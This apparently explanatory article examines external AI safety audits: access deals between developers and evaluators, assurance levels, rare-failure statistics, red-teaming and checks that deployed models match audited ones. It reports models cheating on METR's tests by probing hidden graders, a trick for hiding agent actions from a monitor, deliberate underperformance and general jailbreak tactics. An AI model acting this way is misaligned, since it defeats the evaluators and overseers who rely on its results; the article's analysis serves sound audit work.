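Employees can direct an auditor to the right part of that material. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that staff help outside researchers find their blind spots. For example, an engineer may know that a monitoring tool stopped working for a week, which no auditor would have thought to ask about. But employees can be mistaken, so an auditor still needs to confirm anything important they say. They may also say little if a manager is listening or if they fear for their jobs.

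### Why developers set limits

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic worries that its safety information could be misused and that some details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially valuable.

AI companies also worry that evaluators who work on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The concern is reasonable, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But working with several developers also makes outside evaluators more useful because, as Apollo Research points out, they can pool expertise that no single developer has much commercial reason to build alone.

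Some precautions reduce the risk without reducing what the auditor learns. The auditor can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines, through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. They note that companies already accept similar terms with potential buyers and with people hired to attack their computer systems.

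*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that auditors have secrets too, such as test questions they hold back to protect the integrity of the test. A developer who sees the questions could train the model on them, and running the test on the developer's machines may reveal them to the developer.

The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person familiar with past negotiations said in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. If a developer invented a model design that does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, competitors would want to know about it, and so would anyone assessing whether the company can monitor the model. A secure laptop wouldn't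 help, because the developer would be worried about what the evaluator might remember or publish.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell such audits apart.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Outside evaluations today take anything from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.
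- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the company as a whole. The auditor relies less on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level in the near term.
- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take fewer assumptions for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
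- AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Suppose a developer claims that a monitoring system checks everything its AI agents do inside the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitoring system and accept the developer's word that all the agents run under it. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and read logs, which would probably expose an honest mistake or a careless exaggeration. But the developer would still supply the logs, and could leave out any agents it wanted to hide. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence the developer could not have doctored, such as an independent account of what all the developer's computing hardware was doing.

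Audits at the two feasible levels therefore still rely largely on the company's own statements. An AAL-2 audit may well satisfy an objector who thinks the company has made a mistake, but it should not satisfy one who thinks the company is lying, and no other audit available today would either.

The levels also differ in how well they protect against abstraction errors, or judging the whole from a part. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, including a trick that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from the monitor. If OpenAI had given the two groups only the monitor and a collection of recorded actions, they might have found that the monitor caught 99 out of 100 harmful actions and concluded that the agents were under control. The score would have been accurate, but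 it would not have covered actions that never reached the monitor. METR and Redwood could look for such gaps because OpenAI let them see internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, partly to avoid such errors. This requires a lot of access and time, and two companies began offering more of both in autumn 2026.

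### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The restriction on architecture is the most awkward for an auditor because, as noted above, a model's design can affect how easily people can monitor it.

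METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since readers who see that METR objects to a redaction will suspect that it hides something damaging.

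Anthropic had not always offered such terms. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one person close to the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the third and highest. Second-tier evaluators get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report as a first-tier evaluator. A favourable review from a first-tier evaluator deserves less weight than one from METR, however good the evaluator is, because Anthropic could have held back an unfavourable one.

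Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. METR does have a head start, having reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. But Krell is surely right that six people can review only a sample of what a company this size produces, so the choice of sample matters a great deal.

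### OpenAI and its four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Its agreements with the four research organisations followed on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

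The four assignments differ considerably. METR's main assignment concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training where the model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Assessor | What it will investigate | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training code and data, test results, records of flagged behaviour |
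| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help with debugging and alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with little further detail |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; also, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | For the first task, checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

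At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run. This freedom is valuable, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR's proposal described ideal access as comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted private interviews with staff. It has much broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so two reports that carry METR's name may not rest on similar evidence.

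Goodfire's work may not involve an audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an arrangement that looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns, but the announcement does not specify a claim for it to check.

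OpenAI also wants time to correct problems before assessors make them public. It included this in the principles it published in September, which are covered in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for such disclosure periods. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but is harder to justify for a finding they couldn't use, such as one about how managers approved a release.

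### Apollo's terms

Apollo has been the most open of the four about its terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) states that six of Apollo's people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors.

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research test four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make all four claims with confidence to continue safely. The claims support one another. For instance, a model might behave perfectly in tests because it recognises them, but records of its training and internal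 use could reveal what the tests missed.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. Each will set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might look bad.

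A similar rule applies to the reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. So Apollo could report that a model had tried to disable a monitor but omit the transcript at OpenAI's request. The public would then have to take Apollo's word for it, which may be enough for people who already trust Apollo.

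The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish information based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the information independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

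Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week in March. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs if its access covers that system and that month. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI agreed, the public would get a statement in the company's name, which is better than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal, but perhaps not what the engineer had said. The rule guards against errors and gossip, but it gives OpenAI considerable power over the information it has the most reason to keep quiet.

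### The promise of employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers objected that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that ordinary employees do not need advance permission to talk to their colleagues. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz was more positive about the programme, because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work, but agreed that it did not meet the commitment.

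OpenAI replied that it was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. It said that the attestation process lets assessors use what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company has a point that an evaluator with a specific question may not need everything an employee can see. But employee-like access is valuable mainly because it lets evaluators come across problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement, and tightly scoped access makes that much less likely.

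The publication terms have at least improved since METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site, and both researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. They nevertheless found serious flaws, including a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

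METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closest to assurance level AAL-2, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models and relies less on prepared statements. Apollo's access to OpenAI is comparably deep in places but covers far less of the company, so the breadth of its conclusions will be closer to AAL-1. Neither programme could rule out deliberate deception, but METR would probably be harder to deceive, because its six evaluators can talk to Anthropic's employees much as colleagues do, and any of them might reveal the deception.

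## What tests can and cannot establish

Access determines which tests an auditor can run, but even an auditor with the same access as an employee has to judge a model by a sample of its behaviour. The auditor can test it on thousands of requests, perhaps millions, but the public will send it far more, and some of those will be unlike anything in the tests.

### Three kinds of test

In a capability evaluation, the auditor collects tasks that would be worrying if the model could do them, such as breaking into a practice network. The auditor gives the model the tools it needs, has it attempt each task, and scores the results against an answer key or a rubric. How informative the score is depends on the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that "capture the flag" exercises, which are hacking puzzles, may measure skill at puzzles rather than at attacking real systems. It also says that tests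 can be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that they miss dangers a model already poses.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. They start with a request that the product should refuse, check that it does, and then try to get round the refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or running an automated search for a phrasing that works. If they get an answer, they judge whether it would help someone do harm. Red-teaming yields a list of bypasses and some idea of the effort each took.

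An auditor can also draw a random sample of users' conversations, grade each one and count the failures. This is the most direct way to estimate how often something goes wrong in ordinary use, but the estimate covers only the people who used the product at the time and what they asked. The method also requires customer data, which a developer may withhold even from an embedded evaluator.

Red-teaming can disprove the claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, but it can't prove it. One working bypass is enough to disprove it, and the auditor can give the developer the prompt to try. Even after ten thousand failed attempts, the next one may work. How much those failures count as evidence depends on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried, which an objector usually has to take on trust. Testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's safeguards in thousands of hours of testing before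 launch, but Amazon reported a narrower bypass two days after launch.

However, a bypass disproves only the claim that it contradicts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the model fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can even find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. If the developer claimed only that fewer than one ordinary request in a million gets a harmful answer, testing that claim requires counting how often ordinary requests get one.

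### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor runs *n* trials and sees no failures. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean run would be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

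*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes a thousand trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 0.3% or higher, no more than 5% of thousand-trial tests would have no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%.

To show a failure rate below one in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. A product that fails once in a million uses will still fail about ten times a day if it has 10 million daily uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume of use, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish.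 Whether ten failures a day are tolerable depends heavily on which kind they are.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a test will detect a failure that occurs at a given rate. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%.

| Number of trials | Fails 1 in 1,000 | Fails 1 in 10,000 | Fails 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
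| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

An audit of 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of missing a flaw that causes a failure in one of every 10,000 trials on average. Someone who initially thought a system was equally likely to have that flaw or to never fail should raise their confidence that it never fails from 50% to about 52.5% after a clean result.

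### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without causing a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's fleet had covered roughly 1.3 million miles.

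This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even further, because there would be fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

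Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. With enough money, it can run 3 million trials without waiting decades. But in practice another model has to grade the 3 million answers. If the grader raises a false alarm once in 1,000 answers, people have to read 3,000 of them. If it overlooks subtle failures, the test may report no failures when there were some.

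### A million prompts may not be a million trials

The rule of three assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, spelled out this assumption while defending the RAND conclusion. The assumption holds fairly well for a car on familiar roads but poorly for a chatbot that people keep finding new uses for.

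The rule also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the requests the system will get in use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how badly this assumption can fail. They took 309 harmful requests, had another model write 25 harmless-looking variations of each, and estimated how likely several small open models were to give a harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 45% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the worst of the 25 variations, but nobody designed it as an attack, and an ordinary user might well have typed it.

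Varying the phrasing of prompts matters more than repeating them. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 prompts and sends each one 1,000 times, with no failures. If the model nearly always fails on certain phrasings and never on the others, the repetitions add almost no information. The auditor has in effect tested 1,000 phrasings, so the upper limit on the share that cause failures is about 3 in 1,000. Entering a million trials into the formula would wrongly put the rate below 3 in a million.

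Testing a model on a million different prompts may not be enough to find a rare failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from the public would contain about a hundred.

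The test prompts also have to resemble real ones, and an auditor may have little way to tell whether they do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because each layer adds variation.

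### When someone is searching for the failure

The points above concern people who encounter a failure by accident. The failure rate in ordinary use is very weak evidence of how easily an attacker can find one deliberately.

Suppose one request in a billion bypasses a product's safeguards. With 10 million random requests a day, somebody would find a bypass by chance about once every 100 days. An attacker, however, can choose requests deliberately, using each refusal as a clue and starting with tricks that worked on other models. Once the attacker posts a bypass online, thousands of people can use it the same day. Anyone who copies it is almost certain to succeed, even though the product has not changed.

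Attackers can also repeat a request until it succeeds. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a script that sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer, unless the developer notices and blocks the account.

An auditor who searches for failures and finds none can't infer a failure rate from that result, but can report how many testers took part, how skilled they were, how long they had and what they could see. FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak costs in dollars was a good step in this direction. But such a cost reflects the best attack known at the time, and it can drop suddenly when someone finds a cheaper one.

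### Elicitation

A weak model and a weak testing effort produce the same low score. Elicitation is the effort an auditor makes to bring out the most that a model can do. They try different prompts, give the model better tools and more attempts, remove the safeguards that would make it refuse, and sometimes fine-tune it. The score then shows that the model can do at least this well. Someone with more time, or a better idea, may get more out of it. (A model may also hold back on purpose, which better prompting might not cure.)

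Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people out of their bank details, without using a jailbreak. When they asked once and took the model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. More sampling also changed which models looked safer than others.

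Part of the increase may come from mistakes by the automatic judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. However, the same judge found a harmful reply to only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%.

Good elicitation takes cooperation and time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as coding agents. Many evaluators get less time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

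An objector who is told that a model "could not" do something dangerous should therefore ask how hard the testers tried to make it do so. One check is to use the same methods on a model already known to have the ability. If the methods fail to elicit it from that model, a low score on the disputed model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The developer has little incentive to insist on this check because it would like to report that its model is harmless.

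### Eleven hours or 270

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem, because its score could also be too high. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take.

METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

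METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

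None of the rules is obviously right. A student who copies an answer might have been able to work it out, so counting it as a failure may understate their ability, while counting it as a success credits them with work they didn't do. Discarding the attempt loses data, and here it left METR with none for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Such tasks were already scarce. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were meant to take 16 hours or more.

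METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends partly on the developer's own numbers.

In a dispute, an objector could cite 270 hours and the developer 11.3, and both would be quoting the same auditor. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on the scoring rule before the test, but that would not make either number a better measure of the model. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the parties would have to agree on the wording beforehand too.

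### Estimating failures too rare to see

If a failure is too rare to appear in a test of reasonable size, an auditor can try to estimate its frequency from the queries that came closest to causing it. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in 2025. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does during the test. They then take the ten riskiest queries, measure how quickly the risk rises as queries become rarer, and extend that trend to the number of queries expected in real use.

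The trend is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the probability that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer. Suppose that probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, an auditor who has never seen a harmful answer can forecast a probability of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

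Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and pathogens, using results from 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some errors were very large. The researchers assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

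The method has done worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Their explanation is that a test may lack some rare kind of prompt, and if the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster can make up for the missing data. They propose retraining models so that the forecasts become accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. An objector might reasonably be wary of a model trained to suit the test, and Schwarzer and Niekum themselves recommend checking such models with measurements not used in the training.

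Another approach, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and count each as one failure divided by how many times likelier the alteration made that answer. An answer made 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than by repeatedly sampling the unaltered model. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a black-box auditor cannot use it.

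Yang and colleagues went further by retraining the copy to produce the rare event, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. On the small model GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates fell on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is impressive for 128 samples, although the copy has to be trained first. But the largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model has. The method also estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, so an auditor would still have to decide which prompts to examine.

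These methods can also make a system look safer than it is. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that some estimators return exactly zero when they find no input that triggers the failure, even though the true probability is above zero. In their experiments, on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate did best when they penalised underestimates heavily, while a less biased one usually did best when they penalised both errors about equally. They suggest that auditors assessing catastrophic risks may prefer to err on the high side. A developer whose product stays off the market because of an overestimate will probably want the less biased method, so the parties would do well to agree on a method before anyone runs the test.

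## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

A test result applies only to the system that the auditor tested. On 5 April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. But the voters had used an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The public could download only the standard version, which came about 32nd when LMArena ranked it a few days later. Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer.

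The votes may well have accurately measured the experimental version, but people could learn little from them about the model they could download. Outsiders could discover this because Meta had published the standard model's weights. With a closed model, they would have had to rely mostly on the developer's word.

### What can change

A company that serves a model can replace it with a smaller one or quantize it (store its weights less precisely to save memory and computing power). It can also edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), adjust a classifier or give the model a new tool. Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a provider may switch models for only some requests, for example when its servers are busy. Any of these changes, even an innocent one, can make an audit's conclusion wrong.

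An auditor who checks only the weights can miss important changes to other parts of the system. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new classifier before restoring access in July 2026. If the weights stayed the same, even a perfect check of them would have shown no difference between the June and July products, although the dispute was about the safeguards. The auditor therefore needs to list every component that the conclusion depends on and find a way to check each one.

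### Comparing answers statistically

Checking whether the audited and deployed systems give identical answers to the same questions is unreliable, because the answers can differ even when both systems run the same model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial services and to their own copies of the models, with each model set to pick its most likely token every time. The outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and a single changed token can alter everything after it.

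Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the range of answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems several times and measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between systems A and B is then

distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

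Suppose two answers from A agree at 40% of positions on average, two from B agree at 44%, and an answer from A and one from B agree at 30%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.24. If A and B were the same system, an answer from A would agree with one from B as much as with another from A, and the distance would be close to zero.

Even if the audited system and the one in use are the same, the distance between their two sets of answers will rarely be exactly zero, so the auditor has to find out how large a distance chance alone produces. The auditor can mix the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the systems differ. When the systems are the same, the auditor will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

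Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden pattern in the text). With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It missed the mildest form of quantization much more often.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. If all 31 had been faithful, a 1% rate would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven. Some services were further from the published weights than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services passed. The paper discloses this and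 states that Together AI did not see the results before publication.)

A difference in the answers doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, because ordinary variation in serving software can also cause large differences. Cai and colleagues also found the test easy to evade. When a provider used a quantized model for 20% of requests, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

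Later methods have done better on both counts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the many legitimate ways of serving a model as honest, rather than comparing everything with one reference copy. Its test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested and detected substitution in 10% of requests after a few hundred queries. The test cost a few cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs a copy of the model to score the answers.

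If the model is closed, the auditor can instead save a set of answers during the audit and compare the live product's answers with them. If the developer provides token probabilities, the auditor can compare those too, which Cai and colleagues found gives a much stronger signal than text alone. The strongest check of this kind uses the provider's sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An auditor who has both the weights and the seed can recompute a particular answer and should get nearly the same tokens. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such checks from tests that only compare distributions.

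Statistical tests are only an indirect check on safety. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) reports little association between its measures of difference and a model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, although extreme differences coincided with more failures on long tasks. A more serious problem for an audit is that the tests can miss changes that do affect safety. Gao and colleagues used prompts such as unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs, which a classifier for hacking requests would presumably never block, so switching that classifier off would not change the answers. To check the safeguard, an auditor has to include requests that should trigger it, but a developer who recognises those requests can send them to the audited system and everything else to a cheaper one.

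### Committing to a model in advance

A developer can make a later substitution easier to prove by publishing a hash of the model's weights before the test. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one weight would give a different hash, and finding another set of weights with the same hash is practically impossible. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

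The developer can do the same for the system prompt, the classifier and the list of tools. Someone might guess a short system prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer should add secret random characters to the prompt before hashing it.

An auditor who has the weights can confirm that the tested model matches the published hash. Customers see only answers, so they cannot check whether the model they are using matches it, and a developer could publish one model's hash while serving another. Ruling this out requires a way to verify that the answers come from the model with that hash.

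### Proofs that keep the model secret

The developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model with the published hash produced a particular answer to a particular prompt, without revealing the weights.

Much of a model's computation consists of long sums of products. Suppose a developer claims that a sum of about a billion terms (2^30) comes to a certain total. Checking every term would mean repeating the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck, which replaces this with 30 short rounds between the developer and the verifier. In each round, the developer sends a simple formula consistent with the claimed total. The verifier puts a random number into it, and the result becomes the claimed total for a sum half as long. After the last round, only one value remains, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.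 A developer who started with a false total has to keep giving false answers to stay consistent, and will almost certainly fail because nobody can predict the random numbers.

Steps that aren't simple sums use lookup tables fixed in advance, and the developer proves that every value in those steps came from the tables. Random masking hides the weights. The developer usually derives the random numbers used to check the proof from a hash of the proof so far, so that anyone can check the finished proof later.

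*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, an early proposal for audits. The developer publishes hashes of the training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor then sends a function to run on the data and weights, such as one that counts copyrighted images in the data, and receives the answer with a proof. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against tampering with the training data before the developer hashes it.

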